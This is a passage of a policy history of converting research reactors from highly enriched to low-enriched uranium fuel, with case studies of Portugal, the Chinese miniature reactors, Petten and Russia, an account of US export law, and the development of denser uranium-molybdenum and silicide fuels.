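Free safety analysis was the most common benefit operators received. NNSA's *Research Reactor Conversion* lists it among the agency's standard services, along with feasibility studies and help with buying fuel. It was important at a research reactor in Ukraine that was running out of HEU in 2004 and had to order more fuel by the end of the year. The operators wanted LEU, and the conversion programme was helping them with the safety analysis. Argonne officials warned that if the Ukrainian regulator did not approve the change in time, the operators might order more HEU from Russia.

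The United States also took back used fuel, which could solve an expensive problem for an operator with few other places to send it. It set up the scheme partly to encourage conversion, and accepted used LEU as well as HEU. The operator of Germany's FRJ-2 reactor agreed to convert it as a condition of returning its spent fuel.

Some operators got better facilities. According to GAO, NNSA had improved security at 18 foreign research reactors by August 2009 for about $8 million, an average of less than half a million dollars each. The upgrades were a weak inducement to convert, since reactors that still held HEU received them too. Kyoto University gained something more closely tied to its conversion. It runs a critical assembly, a reactor that produces almost no power and that physicists use to test arrangements of fuel, and in 2004 it had no plans to give up HEU.

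NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes the conversion of a Japanese university's reactor assembly. One of the assembly's three cores switched to silicide fuel in 2024. The other two needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel, which took a decade of joint work. A Korean institute processed the alloy into powder for free, and the French company Framatome CERCA pressed it and devised a special aluminium cladding. The converted assembly can test HALEU fuels for new power reactors, which few facilities can do. But the university lost years of operating time. The assembly stopped running in 2021, and in December 2025 the university was still waiting for the Japanese regulator's permission to restart it.

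Chile's government was willing to convert its reactor to silicide fuel only if Chileans made the fuel in Chile. International partners helped to build a fabrication plant, train its staff and qualify its fuel. The conversion took ten years, longer than the usual estimate, and left Chile able to make its own fuel elements. This is probably the most generous bargain on record, although the National Academies' account does not include the cost.

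Mexico did not want to convert its one reactor through a bilateral deal with Washington. It had been willing to convert in 2004 but lacked the money, and in 2005 it agreed to convert by 2011 under a pact with the United States and Canada. But the government wanted an international body to handle the supply of new fuel and the return of the old. Mexico received the same fuel as it would have under a bilateral deal, but the IAEA arranged the policy agreements, inspected fuel in France and Mexico, and acted as go-between when the fuel changed hands.

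Libya worried about safety because its reactor was to use a new Russian LEU fuel that no research reactor had run on before. An international fuel expert and a Libyan counterpart reviewed quality control at the Russian factory. At the reactor, an international team helped install an underwater inspection system, a custom endoscope for examining the fuel's surface, and a "sipping" facility, which samples the water along a used fuel element to find leaks. The team then trained local staff to use the equipment, so the Libyans could check the fuel themselves instead of relying on the supplier's word.

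### The Portuguese reactor

The conversion of Portugal's one-megawatt research reactor, at Sacavém near Lisbon, is one of the best documented. Scientists used the reactor for tasks such as irradiating electronic circuits and calibrating dark matter detectors. It started on LEU in 1961 and later switched to HEU for economic reasons. *Commissioning of the New LEU Core of the Portuguese Research Reactor* (Marques, Barradas and colleagues, 2008) describes its return to LEU.

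A deadline for removing the old fuel prompted the conversion. In 1999 Portugal declared its interest in the American take-back scheme and committed itself to stop using HEU after 12 May 2006 and to return all of it by 12 May 2009. In 2004 GAO listed the reactor as due either to convert or to close, but funding came only in mid-2005. The Energy Department extended the permission to use HEU until 31 May 2007 to keep the interruption short.

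| Milestone | Planned | Actual | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed | Mid-2005 | Mid-2005 | None |
| Feasibility checked | End of 2005 | End of 2005 | None |
| Safety analyses finished | Mid-2006 | End of 2006 | About 6 months |
| Agreement on project and supply | Mid-2006 | Early 2007 | About half a year |
| Fuel made | End of 2006 | End of 2006 | None |
| Licence granted | End of 2006 | August 2007 | About 8 months |
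| New fuel loaded | Early 2007 | September 2007 | 6 to 8 months |

The engineering work kept closest to the schedule. CERCA made the fuel on time, but the fuel then waited about eight months for a licence. The reactor's staff submitted their safety documents six months late, then sent revised versions in June 2007 after the IAEA raised questions. The Portuguese regulator approved the conversion in August, after the IAEA wrote in support. By then the extension had run out, so for more than three months the reactor could not use its old fuel and did not yet have the new fuel in place.

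The operators chose silicide fuel at the approved limit of 4.8 gU/cm3, because many reactors used it and several firms made it. They kept 18 plates in each standard assembly and 12 assemblies in the core, but raised the uranium-235 in a standard assembly from 265 g to 376 g. This 42% increase corresponds to a penalty factor of 1.4, towards the lower end of the National Academies' range. If the old fuel was 93% enriched, the total uranium in a standard assembly rose by a factor of 6.7, from about 285 g to about 1,900 g.

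Part of the extra uranium-235 was there to make the fuel last longer. The take-back scheme would accept fuel only until May 2016, and the designers wanted to have as few assemblies to dispose of as possible. With this loading, the reactor needed only 14 assemblies to run until then.

After the change, the team measured the flux of slow neutrons at 13 positions in and around the core. They could compare eight of these with measurements from a similar HEU core of February 1990. The ratio of the old flux to the new ranged from 0.7 to 1.1, averaging 0.9 ± 0.3. A ratio below 1 means the flux was higher with LEU, but the uncertainty is much too large to call that an improvement. Marques and colleagues concluded that there was no clear loss or gain. The two cores differed slightly in layout. Nobody had yet measured the flux in the beam tubes, so the finding applies only to experiments in the reactor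 pool.

The scientists did gain two new places to irradiate samples. To improve the cooling margins, the designers had put hollow dummy assemblies into the core, and two of these had neutron fluxes of 1.8 and 1.9 × 10¹³ per square centimetre per second. The highest flux among the eight compared positions was 0.77 × 10¹³. The improvement came from rearranging the core, which the conversion prompted, and did not depend on the fuel's enrichment.

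According to Marques and colleagues, the most challenging part of the project was the project and supply agreement between the IAEA, the United States and Portugal. It took several rounds with both governments, the IAEA and the European Commission, and was concluded about half a year late. This was difficult even though Portugal was a friendly country that wanted the conversion, the fuel was an established product and the United States was sharing the cost.

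### The small Chinese-built reactors

The nearest thing to a direct swap of one core for another took place in the Miniature Neutron Source Reactors, which China built at home and for Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. They run at about 30 kilowatts, roughly a thirtieth of the Portuguese reactor's power, and universities and institutes use them for teaching and for analyzing soil, food and mineral samples. Each core holds about 1 kg of uranium enriched to more than 90%.

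None of the host countries had ever committed to reducing its use of HEU. In 2005 the US programme set up a project through the IAEA to study whether the reactors could convert, and every country with such a reactor took part. The study found that LEU enriched to about 12.5% would work. By the arithmetic of the previous section, replacing 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium would then take at least 7.2 kg (90 / 12.5). Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne, NNSA collaborate with China to convert microreactor* calls doing this in so small a reactor, without losing any of its functions, "a substantial challenge".

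Because the reactors were nearly alike, the partners could share much of the work. The IAEA project produced one general safety report that each operator could adapt. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, which helped make the new cores, built a test facility with American help. Its staff could run each core there at almost zero power, measure it and adjust it before shipping it to its reactor. Each old core was to go back to China. From 2011, an IAEA working group coordinated the decisions and shipments.

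China converted one of its own reactors first. Ghana followed in 2017 and Nigeria in late 2018. According to the American Nuclear Society, Nigeria's was the last of Africa's 11 operating research reactors to use HEU. Even with a shared design and a willing supplier, the first conversion abroad came 12 years after the project started.

| Reactor | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| China, Shanghai | Closed by 2007 |
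| China, Shandong | Shut down in 2010 |
| China, first to convert | Running on LEU |
| Ghana | Converted in 2017 |
| Nigeria | Converted in 2018 |
| China, Shenzhen University | On HEU in June 2020, conversion planned |
| Iran | On HEU in June 2020 |
| Pakistan | On HEU in June 2020 |
| Syria | On HEU, in technical talks in June 2026 |

The entries for Shenzhen, Iran and Pakistan come from NTI, which said in 2020 that the partners were still discussing which reactor should be next. One such core contains about a fiftieth of the uranium needed for a gun-type bomb, so each swap removes little material. But it removes all the fuel an operator might otherwise keep for decades, and it leaves no core half-converted.

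Syria now looks like the most active case. North Press' *Syria discusses low-enriched fuel for MNSR reactor in Vienna* reports that Syrian officials spent a week at the IAEA in June 2026 discussing the technical requirements with experts from the United States, Canada and other countries. In Qatar News Agency's *Head of AECS to QNA*, Mudar Al Akleh, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, said he expected the reactor's power and neutron flux to stay the same, and that LEU would avoid the international restrictions that had limited its fuel supply. The talks also covered new radiation monitoring, better security, upgraded research facilities and training. Al Akleh gave no date for the conversion.

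## Fuel-supply rules as pressure, and the reactors beyond their reach

An operator who turned down free analysis and help with fuel still had to refuel the reactor at some point. The United States was the only seller of HEU for most Western-built reactors abroad, and it used that position to press for conversion. The pressure worked on operators whose reactors burned fuel quickly. It had little effect on those whose first core would last for decades, and none on countries that made their own fuel.

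### Three conditions for a shipment

The main rule is the Schumer Amendment, part of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. Its sponsor was Charles Schumer, then a member of the House of Representatives, and a young congressional aide named Alan Kuperman drafted it. According to the text in Argonne National Laboratory's *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license an export of HEU for a research or test reactor only if it finds that:

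- there is no LEU fuel that the reactor can use,
- the buyer has promised to switch to LEU fuel as soon as there is one that the reactor can use, and
- the US government is actively developing such a fuel.

The same conditions apply to targets, the pieces of uranium that some reactors irradiate to make medical isotopes.

Under the law, a fuel "can be used" in a reactor if the conversion programme has qualified it and it allows "the large majority" of current and planned experiments and isotope production, without a large percentage increase in the total cost of running the reactor. This standard could require operators to accept larger losses than the programme's own principles did, since those allowed only marginal ones. An operator who stood to lose a few experiments could still argue that LEU was unsuitable, but could no longer count on buying American HEU in the meantime.

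The third condition applies to the US government. If the Energy Department stops work on a substitute fuel, the commission cannot license HEU for the reactors that need one. Work on denser fuels stopped around 1990 and did not resume until 1996, so for a few years the commission would have struggled to find that the department was developing a substitute for the most powerful reactors.

These conditions put the most pressure on the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands, which used 38 kg of HEU a year and needed regular resupply. A suitable LEU fuel was already on sale, but in the mid-1990s the reactor's managers were refusing to convert. Euratom began negotiating to buy HEU for the reactor from Russia instead.

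Kuperman and Leventhal reported in *HEU Core Conversion of Russian Production Reactors* (1998) that a new manager at Petten was willing to convert the reactor there. They pointed out that a formal commitment would make the reactor eligible for American HEU until conversion was complete, so it did not need Russian fuel. The operator later signed an agreement with the United States, and the reactor had converted by 2008.

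Kuperman and Paul Leventhal worked for the Nuclear Control Institute, which campaigned for conversion, and Kuperman had written the law, so they had reason to think well of it. But GAO also concluded that American policy had led Petten's operator to agree to convert, because the operator wanted HEU until it could convert and wanted to send its spent fuel back to the United States.

The second reason may have mattered as much as the first. In December 2001 the Russian government approved an agreement with Euratom to sell Petten fresh fuel, but that would not have removed the American fuel already in Petten's storage ponds. The United States had let its take-back policy for HEU fuel lapse in 1988 and restored it only in 1996. During those years it had less to offer or withhold when it wanted operators to cooperate.

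### How much of the fall in exports the rules explain

The United States exported nearly 700 kg of HEU in 1978, about 160 kg in 1990, and none in 1995 or 1996. Kuperman and Leventhal report exports of 1.5 tonnes in 1977 and none in the five years to 1998, except for a shipment to France that the buyer had to dilute to LEU.

Before Congress passed the Schumer Amendment, annual U.S. exports of highly enriched uranium had already fallen by about 540 kg, more than three-quarters of the total decline since 1978. The amendment can explain at most the remaining 160 kg.

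Conversion explains some of the earlier fall, though probably less than half. Argonne officials told GAO in 2004 that the 39 reactors that had converted or begun to convert since 1978 once used a total of just over 240 kg of HEU a year. Some of these were American and never needed exports, and others converted after 1990. The Carter administration's 1977 limits on supply must also have discouraged sales. Reactor closures and operators running down their stocks probably account for much of the rest.

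The 1992 amendment did make the decline harder to reverse. A later president could drop Carter's restrictions, which were a matter of policy, but loosening the amendment's conditions took another act of Congress.

Ending exports also did not end the use of HEU. In 2006 Glaser and von Hippel cited an Energy Department estimate that Western-designed reactors, including American ones, still consumed about 500 kg of HEU a year.

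The three conditions were still law in March 2026, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. They let a reactor that cannot yet convert keep receiving HEU if its operator has promised to convert, so they have never amounted to a ban. Belgium's BR2 has received HEU on these terms for decades. The table lists BR2's two most recent large licences and two newer export cases.

| Date | Destination | Material | Purpose |
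|---|---|---|---|
| Requested in 2016 | BR2, Belgium | 144 kg of HEU | Fuel |
| Licensed in May 2023 | BR2, Belgium | 113.2 kg of HEU | Fuel |
| Licensed in December 2025 | Kijang reactor, South Korea | 4.62 g of HEU | Neutron monitors |
| Requested in May 2026 | High Flux Reactor, Grenoble, France | 673 kg of LEU | Fuel |

The BR2 figures come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US to export HEU fuel for the BR2 reactor in Belgium* (2022). The two shipments total about 257 kg, enough for five gun-type bombs, and went to a reactor whose owner wants to convert it. HEU shipments to BR2 may soon end. The panel's *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026) reports that the operator has asked the Belgian regulator for permission to run on LEU. Once BR2 can use LEU, the first condition will rule out further HEU for it.

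The Korean licence covers less than 5 grams of HEU in instruments that measure neutron flux (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Small HEU shipment licensed for South Korea's Kijang reactor*, 2025).

The French application is a better sign of where exports are heading. The Grenoble reactor also had to wait for a denser fuel, and as late as 2021 Kuperman petitioned the commission over a proposed shipment of HEU for it. The uranium in the new application, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) passed to the Energy Department in June, is enriched to no more than 19.95%.

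### Why operators watched their rivals

Research reactors compete for scientists, experiments and, in some cases, isotope customers. An operator that converts may lose some neutron flux or pay more for fuel, which gives rivals that keep HEU an advantage. Each operator's willingness to convert therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

Leventhal and Kuperman built a principle on this, which they called universality, and presented it at the conversion programme's 1995 international meeting in Paris. Under this principle, every reactor that could use an existing LEU fuel had to convert, the others had to convert once the programme had qualified a fuel for them, and nobody was to build a new reactor that used HEU. They argued that operators had accepted the costs of conversion because these rules guaranteed that competitors would bear them too.

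Much of the record up to 1998 fitted the principle. Kuperman and Leventhal counted 14 new reactors of at least one megawatt, started or planned since 1987, that were intended to use LEU. The only planned exception was Germany's FRM II. China and France had both chosen LEU for their next powerful reactors. Designing a new reactor for LEU is easier than converting an old one, which may partly explain the pattern, so the count does not prove that universality was the cause.

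Kuperman and Leventhal also worried about a plan the United States and Russia were considering to fuel three Russian military reactors with HEU. The reactors would stop making weapon-grade plutonium but still supply heat and electricity to nearby towns. They would have needed about 3.6 tonnes of fresh HEU a year, while all the world's research reactors and isotope producers together needed less than one tonne. Kuperman and Leventhal warned that Western operators would ask why Russia could be trusted with HEU and they could not. Operators who had already converted would have been penalised for their good faith.

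South Africa's SAFARI-1 reactor offers a more direct test. It was similar to the reactor at Petten, and South Africa and the Netherlands were both large producers of medical isotopes, so they competed for the same customers. In 1995 both operators were refusing to convert. In July 2004 GAO reported that Petten planned to convert and SAFARI-1 did not. By 2008 both reactors had converted. A former State Department official recalled that the South African operator would not have cooperated until it knew that Petten was converting.

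This is one official's memory, but the order of events supports it. South Africa had also enriched uranium for its own nuclear weapons, so it probably depended less than the Dutch on American deliveries, which makes a rival's decision a more likely cause. But Petten's decision may instead have reassured the South Africans that a reactor like theirs could convert without much trouble. In that case they were waiting for evidence about the fuel and cared less about losing customers, though the delay would have been the same.

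### Reactors that needed no deliveries

The export conditions put no pressure on reactors with lifetime cores, because their operators never needed more fuel. GAO found such reactors in Britain, France, Japan and the Netherlands, with no plans to convert. They also had no spent fuel to dispose of, so the United States could not use the take-back scheme to press them to convert either.

In 2004, GAO counted 20 foreign reactors as able to convert. The two that used the most fuel, Petten and Germany's FRJ-2, had agreed to do so. Of the other 18, only one had definite plans to convert, though three more were due to close or might convert.

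For a long time the programme accepted this. In 1998 its target was international trade in HEU, which left out reactors that bought none. Kuperman and Leventhal noted that there were no plans to convert low-power reactors with lifetime cores, except at American universities, where security was traditionally lax.

That made much less sense once the main worry had shifted from diversion to theft, because a thief cares how much uranium a building holds, not how fast the reactor uses it. Critical assemblies use almost no fuel, but some hold more HEU than any large research reactor. According to Glaser and von Hippel, one at Obninsk in Russia had 8.7 tonnes, mostly in tens of thousands of disks less than two inches across. Such fuel is only slightly radioactive, so a thief could carry it away without much danger.

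Worldwide, Glaser and von Hippel counted at least 38 HEU-fuelled critical assemblies and 19 pulsed reactors, which produce short bursts of neutrons. These made up about half of all HEU-fuelled reactors, and the American programme left most of them out. Owners could have closed many of them instead of converting them, because computer simulations could now do the same work. But the programme promoted conversion and had avoided asking owners to shut reactors down.

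Supply rules put no pressure on operators with plenty of fuel left. To reach them, the United States later had to offer to replace an old core, at its own expense, with LEU fuel that would last as long.

### Russia

More than 40% of the civilian research reactors still using HEU in 2016 were in Russia, according to the National Academies. Russia was operating 32 of them, about half of which were critical assemblies and similar facilities. It enriches its own uranium and makes its own fuel, so the United States could not pressure it by withholding supplies.

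Russia did much more to convert reactors abroad than at home. The Soviet Union began lowering the enrichment of its exported fuel at about the time the American programme started. Russia later worked with the United States to develop LEU fuels for its foreign customers and took back most of their HEU. By 2016 nearly all Russian-fuelled civilian reactors abroad had converted. Russia had a commercial reason to continue, because it could sell denser LEU fuels to foreign operators who wanted better performance.

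The Soviet government had rejected conversion at home on the grounds that the country already had nuclear weapons. The argument is partly right. Replacing HEU in a country without nuclear weapons makes it harder for that country to build one, while a government with thousands of warheads gains nothing by taking HEU from a research reactor. But HEU can also be stolen, as the Podolsk case showed, and the argument doesn't address that.

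Russian officials preferred to guard the uranium against theft where it was, and their confidence in that protection made conversion seem less urgent. In 2003 the minister for atomic energy said that terrorist organisations were not capable of building a nuclear bomb. Some Russian specialists even argued that LEU was the greater danger, because it was more widely available and less strictly controlled, and a country could enrich it further.

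Russia also had financial and practical reasons not to convert. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, wanted profitable projects and expected LEU fuel to cost more. Two reactors at Dimitrovgrad ran on partly used fuel from a third, the powerful SM-3. Those two could have run on LEU, but the SM-3 would have lost performance with it, and Russia had no plans to end the arrangement.

Russian reactor operators were often keener than their government to move away from HEU. In 2002 the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow asked for American help to close most of its 12 HEU-fuelled critical assemblies. But when presidents Bush and Putin agreed to cooperate on reactor conversion in February 2005, they limited it to "third countries". Glaser and von Hippel reported that Russian officials then used the agreement as a reason to suspend talks about their own reactors. The two writers blamed the White House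 for accepting the limit, and thought that senior American officials had not been properly informed.

From 2012, American and Russian engineers studied six Russian reactors together and found that some could convert to LEU. This cooperation eventually led to one conversion, of the small Argus reactor at the Kurchatov Institute. The studies also suggested that most of Russia's other research reactors could convert without losing performance, if the government made conversion enough of a priority to pay for it.

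Russia effectively ended its cooperation with the United States on nuclear security in 2014, as relations between them worsened. Rosatom would no longer accept American money for work outside its own priorities, and the Energy Department and Congress stopped funding the Russian programmes. The National Academies concluded that the United States and other countries had little influence left over Russia's decisions, but thought customers might have some. Russia planned to sell more medical isotopes abroad, and foreign buyers could insist on isotopes from reactors that used only LEU.

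Self-sufficiency alone does not explain Russia's refusal. China also had nuclear weapons and made its own fuel, and in 2004 the Energy Department left Chinese reactors off its target list because China was not cooperating. Three years later China converted its most powerful research reactor and the critical assembly attached to it. A government that does not need American fuel can still decide to convert, but the United States cannot use fuel supply to make it convert.

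North Korea, which has a research reactor from the Soviet Union, would not engage with the programme at all.

### Exceptions at home

A supplier that asks foreigners to give up HEU is in a weak position if its own reactors still use it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began drafting a rule for American reactors in 1984 and adopted it in 1986. The rule requires research reactors licensed by the commission to convert once a suitable LEU fuel is available and the federal government provides the money.

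The State Department doubted at the time that converting American reactors would do much to persuade foreign operators. In 2004, an Energy Department official told GAO that these conversions supported the effort abroad. But under the rule, an operator's duty to convert depended on government funding. The official in charge of university reactors had asked for conversion money, and the White House budget office had not approved the requests.

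The funding clause also meant that General Electric did not have to convert its test reactor in California during its legal dispute with the Energy Department, because the rule did not require conversion without federal money. The conversion programme had money and political support by 2016, but for years the dispute had kept it from paying the reactor's operators even to discuss a conversion.

The Energy Department's own reactors were outside the rule because the commission does not license them, and the department was in no hurry to convert them. In 2004 one of them, NRAD in Idaho, could have used an existing LEU fuel, but the official responsible told GAO that buying it would take money from other work at the site. The reactor also had enough HEU for the rest of its life, and the buildings around it held material that terrorists would find more attractive. Foreign operators with lifetime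 cores could have given much the same answer. By 2016 the National Academies no longer listed NRAD among the American reactors using HEU.

From about 1983 the department was also planning a powerful new reactor at Oak Ridge, the Advanced Neutron Source, which was to run on HEU. For a decade, one part of the department was designing an HEU reactor while another was asking foreign scientists to do without HEU. The department dropped the project in 1995, mainly, it seems, because of its cost. The choice of fuel had also aroused opposition, and Kuperman and Leventhal counted the cancellation as a success for conversion.

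Congress then weakened the export law. In August 2005 President Bush signed an energy bill with a provision from Senator Richard Burr that exempted isotope producers in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands from the Schumer conditions. These producers used HEU targets to make molybdenum-99, which decays into the most widely used isotope in medical imaging. Isotope producers worldwide used about 85 kg of HEU a year. The large ones had built expensive plants designed for HEU, and switching to LEU would have added costs and waste.

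Supporters of the exemption said that patients came first. In a Senate speech, *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, Burr (2005) warned that a policy that cut off these isotopes would damage doctors' ability to diagnose disease. Amlin's *Hill Weakens Uranium Export Rules* reports that Schumer and the Republican senator Jon Kyl replied that the existing conditions had never interrupted the supply.

The record supports Schumer and Kyl. The 1992 law allowed exports to a producer that was cooperating on a substitute, and the commission licensed 3 kg of HEU for Canadian targets on that basis in June 1998. The Senate voted 52 to 46 to keep the conditions, but a House-Senate committee restored the exemption in the final bill, which both chambers passed. Nordion, a Canadian producer, had lobbied for the change since 2003.

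The exemption did not affect reactor fuel, but it removed one of the main reasons for isotope producers to convert. It also undermined the claim that everyone had to accept the same rules, since producers in five countries had won an exception by lobbying. Work on international guidelines for HEU stopped soon afterwards.

Congress reversed course in the American Medical Isotopes Production Act, which became law in January 2013. According to the Federal Register (2020), the act would ban HEU exports for isotope production after seven years, but only if the secretaries of energy and health certified that other sources could supply enough molybdenum-99 for American patients. Those supplies were still insufficient in January 2020, and the government postponed the ban for two years. The Department of Energy (2021) then announced that supplies were sufficient, effective 2 January 2022. The commission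 had issued its last export licence for isotope production in April 2020, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States secures HEU-free supply of Mo-99* (2021).

The ban addressed Burr's objection by taking effect only after patients no longer depended on HEU. By then, isotope producers had been exempt from the Schumer conditions for more than 16 years.

A newer exception is a small experimental reactor planned for Idaho National Laboratory. Physics Today's *DOE plans bomb-grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor* (2023) reported that the Energy Department and two companies, Southern Company and TerraPower, intended to fuel it with more than 600 kg of weapon-grade HEU. The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment would test a reactor with fuel dissolved in molten salt, producing only 200 kilowatts of heat and running for six months. Its single load of fuel would contain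 about two and a half times as much HEU as the first 39 converted reactors had used in a year.

In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's letter *Proposed MCRE Reactor Violates U.S. Nonproliferation Policy of HEU Minimization* (2023), a group of nonproliferation specialists asked the department to reconsider and estimated that the fuel would be enough for dozens of nuclear weapons. The project breaks the part of the universality principle that forbids new HEU reactors, but no American law forbids it. The Schumer Amendment covers only exports, and the 1986 rule covers only reactors that the commission licenses.

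The department went ahead. Spangler reported in December 2025, in *Idaho lab produces first-ever fuel for fast molten salt reactor experiment*, that the laboratory had begun full-scale production of the fuel. The experiment is due to start in the 2030s, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *INL begins fuel salt production for MCRE*.

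## Developing new fuel for the most powerful research reactors

American export law lets a reactor keep receiving HEU while no LEU fuel can replace it, provided the United States is developing one that can. Serious work on LEU fuel for the most powerful reactors began in the late 1990s. As of late 2026, none of the big American reactors had converted.

In 2016 the National Academies counted seven American and five European reactors that could not convert on any LEU fuel then on sale, as well as more than a dozen of Russian design. They are known as high-performance research reactors. Six of the American ones are still in the fuel programme:

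- the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) in Idaho and the critical assembly attached to it
- the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) at Oak Ridge
- the reactors of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Maryland.

At the end of the 1990s, engineers estimated that most of the world's high-performance reactors needed a fuel layer with 6.5 to 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter (gU/cm3). Silicide could reach 6.5 gU/cm3 only if its particles filled about 60% of the layer, which is more than fabricators can roll reliably. Later calculations raised the minimum for most of the American reactors to about 9 gU/cm3.

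The best candidate was an alloy of uranium and molybdenum. Uranium metal is very dense, but only one of its crystal forms, the gamma phase, stays stable under irradiation. Molybdenum keeps the metal in that form but also absorbs neutrons, so designers add as little as they can. They settled on 7 or 9% molybdenum by weight for particles dispersed in aluminium and 10% for solid foils, which fabricators have to make at higher temperatures.

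### The plates that swelled

Two quantities describe how hard a test is on a fuel. Power density is the heat each cubic centimetre gives off at a given moment, and fission density is the number of fissions in each cubic centimetre so far. A fuel can fail because it runs too hot or has accumulated too much damage.

The first tests went well. In IRIS-1, the French atomic energy commission irradiated full-size plates of uranium-molybdenum particles in ordinary aluminium, with 8.0 to 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. At a modest power density of 12 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, the plates reached 4.5 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimetre and thickened by only about 0.07 millimetres. Much smaller plates that Argonne was testing in Idaho at the same time reached 6.0 × 10²¹. European and American engineers thought they were close to qualifying the fuel.

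Two more tests of full-size plates, IRIS-2 and FUTURE, ran at 20 and 30 kilowatts per cubic centimetre. In 2003, plates in both tests failed before reaching 2.5 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimetre, little more than half of what IRIS-1 had survived. They bulged sharply in one spot, a failure engineers call pillowing.

Microscopy showed that the cause was a reaction between the fuel particles and the aluminium around them. The reaction forms a glassy layer on each particle. At high power, this layer grew so much that large voids opened in the fuel, and the weakened plate failed.

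Argonne's researchers then re-examined some of their small plates and found the same process at an early stage. The plates had been too small to pillow. IRIS-1 had also been misleading, because it ran at low power and used ground powder, the only kind available when the test began. The jagged ground particles held the layer together better than the smooth spheres in the later tests, which fabricators make by atomizing molten alloy. But the alloy is too ductile to grind on an industrial scale, so factories could not use ground powder.

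Engineers tried two ways to limit the reaction between the aluminium and the fuel particles. One was to mix silicon into the aluminium, which slows the reaction. Plates with 2% silicon stayed stable in the IRIS-3 test, and a later test, E-FUTURE, used 4% and 6%. The other, used in the SELENIUM test, was to coat each particle with silicon or zirconium nitride to keep the aluminium away from it. Both worked up to about 4.5 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimetre, or a burnup of roughly 60% of the uranium-235.

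Then the plates began to swell quickly again between 4.7 and 5.0 × 10²¹, short of the 6.8 × 10²¹ needed to cover all the European reactors. The reaction with aluminium could not be the cause this time, because plates with zirconium nitride coatings had hardly any reaction layer and still swelled. The leading explanation in 2016 was that the alloy itself recrystallizes into finer grains and swells as it does so. The next idea was to heat-treat the powder beforehand to give it larger grains.

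The remedies were already good enough for some reactors. The High Flux Reactor at Grenoble replaces its fuel early, at about 2.0 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimetre, so a fuel proven to 4.5 × 10²¹ leaves a wide margin. South Korea designed its new Kijang reactor to run on dispersed uranium-molybdenum fuel at low power density. Early test plates with silicon behaved much like those in IRIS-3.

### One fuel or several

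Fuel made of dispersed particles can hold at most about 8.5 gU/cm3, which is too little for some American reactors. A solid foil of the alloy can hold up to 15.9 gU/cm3. The American conversion office decided to develop the foil for all its high-performance reactors, a policy known as "one-for-all". It wanted to pay for one development programme instead of two and to share the fixed costs of one production line among all the users.

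In the first small test plates, the aluminium cladding peeled away from the foil. A thin layer of zirconium between the two fixed this. Later plates survived very high burnup, so by 2016 the National Academies were fairly confident that the fuel would perform in a reactor.

They were less sure that anyone could make it at a reasonable cost. A fabricator has to cast the alloy, cover it with zirconium, weld it into a steel can and roll it hot. The fabricator then takes the foil out of the can, cold-rolls and cuts it, puts it in an aluminium case and bonds the layers in a hot press. Dispersion fuel requires none of the foil steps. BWXT, the American fabricator, estimated in 2014 that Missouri's fuel would cost 28% more to make than its HEU fuel and NIST's 20% more, while ATR's and MIT's would cost about the same as before or slightly less. BWXT left out the cost of the cast alloy and assumed,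 though nobody had yet shown it, that as many plates would pass inspection as in the established HEU process.

European operators had less reason to take the risk. Dispersion fuel was dense enough for all their reactors except Germany's FRM II, and the French manufacturer CERCA had decades of experience with similar plates. CERCA also had to make a profit, whereas the American government was funding its fuel as a public good. The European consortium, HERACLES, therefore made dispersed uranium-molybdenum its first choice, with foil for FRM II and a denser silicide fuel as a backup.

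The backup has since overtaken the first choice. *Qualification of advanced LEU fuels for high-power research reactor conversion designs* (Holmström, Baumeister and Wight, 2025) still lists all three fuels as candidates, but the Europeans were then preparing only silicide and foil for larger, more realistic tests. Because HERACLES had kept developing several fuels, it did not have to start again when dispersed uranium-molybdenum fell behind.

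### Why the largest users matter to the rest

A fuel line costs a good deal to run however few plates it makes. If its fixed costs are F a year and it makes N plates, each plate has to carry

fixed cost per plate = F / N.

ATR accounts for about half of BWXT's research reactor work and HFIR for about a third. The MIT, Missouri and NIST reactors share the remaining sixth. Suppose these proportions hold for the new fuel:

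| Reactors using the line | Plates made | Fixed cost per plate |
|---|---|---|
| All five | N | F / N |
| All but one of the three small users | about 0.94N | about 1.06 F / N |
| All but HFIR | about 0.67N | 1.5 F / N |
| Only the three small users | about 0.17N | 6 F / N |

A small user could leave without much effect on the others, but if both large users left, the fixed cost per plate would be six times as high. The price would rise by less than that, because the costs of materials and labour per plate would not rise sixfold, but the National Academies still expected the cost per plate to increase dramatically. Both large reactors belong to the Energy Department, so the cost of converting the other three, which belong to two universities and a standards laboratory, depends largely on what the department does with its own.

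The HFIR conversion project has already dropped foil fuel. The reactor's core has 540 curved plates, and the fuel layer in each varies in thickness to even out the heat. Some plates also contain boron, which absorbs neutrons early in the fuel's life. This shape was so difficult to make from foil that BWXT estimated the fuel would cost 81% more than the present fuel. In *A Plan to Qualify New Fuel for the High Flux Isotope Reactor*, Shokes, Miller and colleagues (2023) report that designers began studying silicide for HFIR in 2017 and that the project officially adopted it in 2019.

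Based on the table, this raises the fixed cost per foil plate by half for the other reactors. The real increase is probably smaller, because HFIR's plates would have needed equipment that no other reactor used. But ATR now accounts for about three-quarters of the expected demand for foil, and if it stayed out too, the fixed cost per plate would then quadruple.

Silicide is not an easy solution for HFIR either. The 1988 approval was based on tests at a heat flux of up to 1.4 megawatts per square metre and fuel temperatures of about 130°C, and HFIR will exceed both. Its fuel may also need a uranium density of up to 5.6 gU/cm3, above the approved 4.8. HFIR's operators have asked for measurements that the original researchers never made, including how well silicide conducts heat after irradiation. They also want to know how much radioactive material damaged fuel would release, though they won't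 need this if they can show that the reactor would be safe even if all of it escaped.

### The slipping dates

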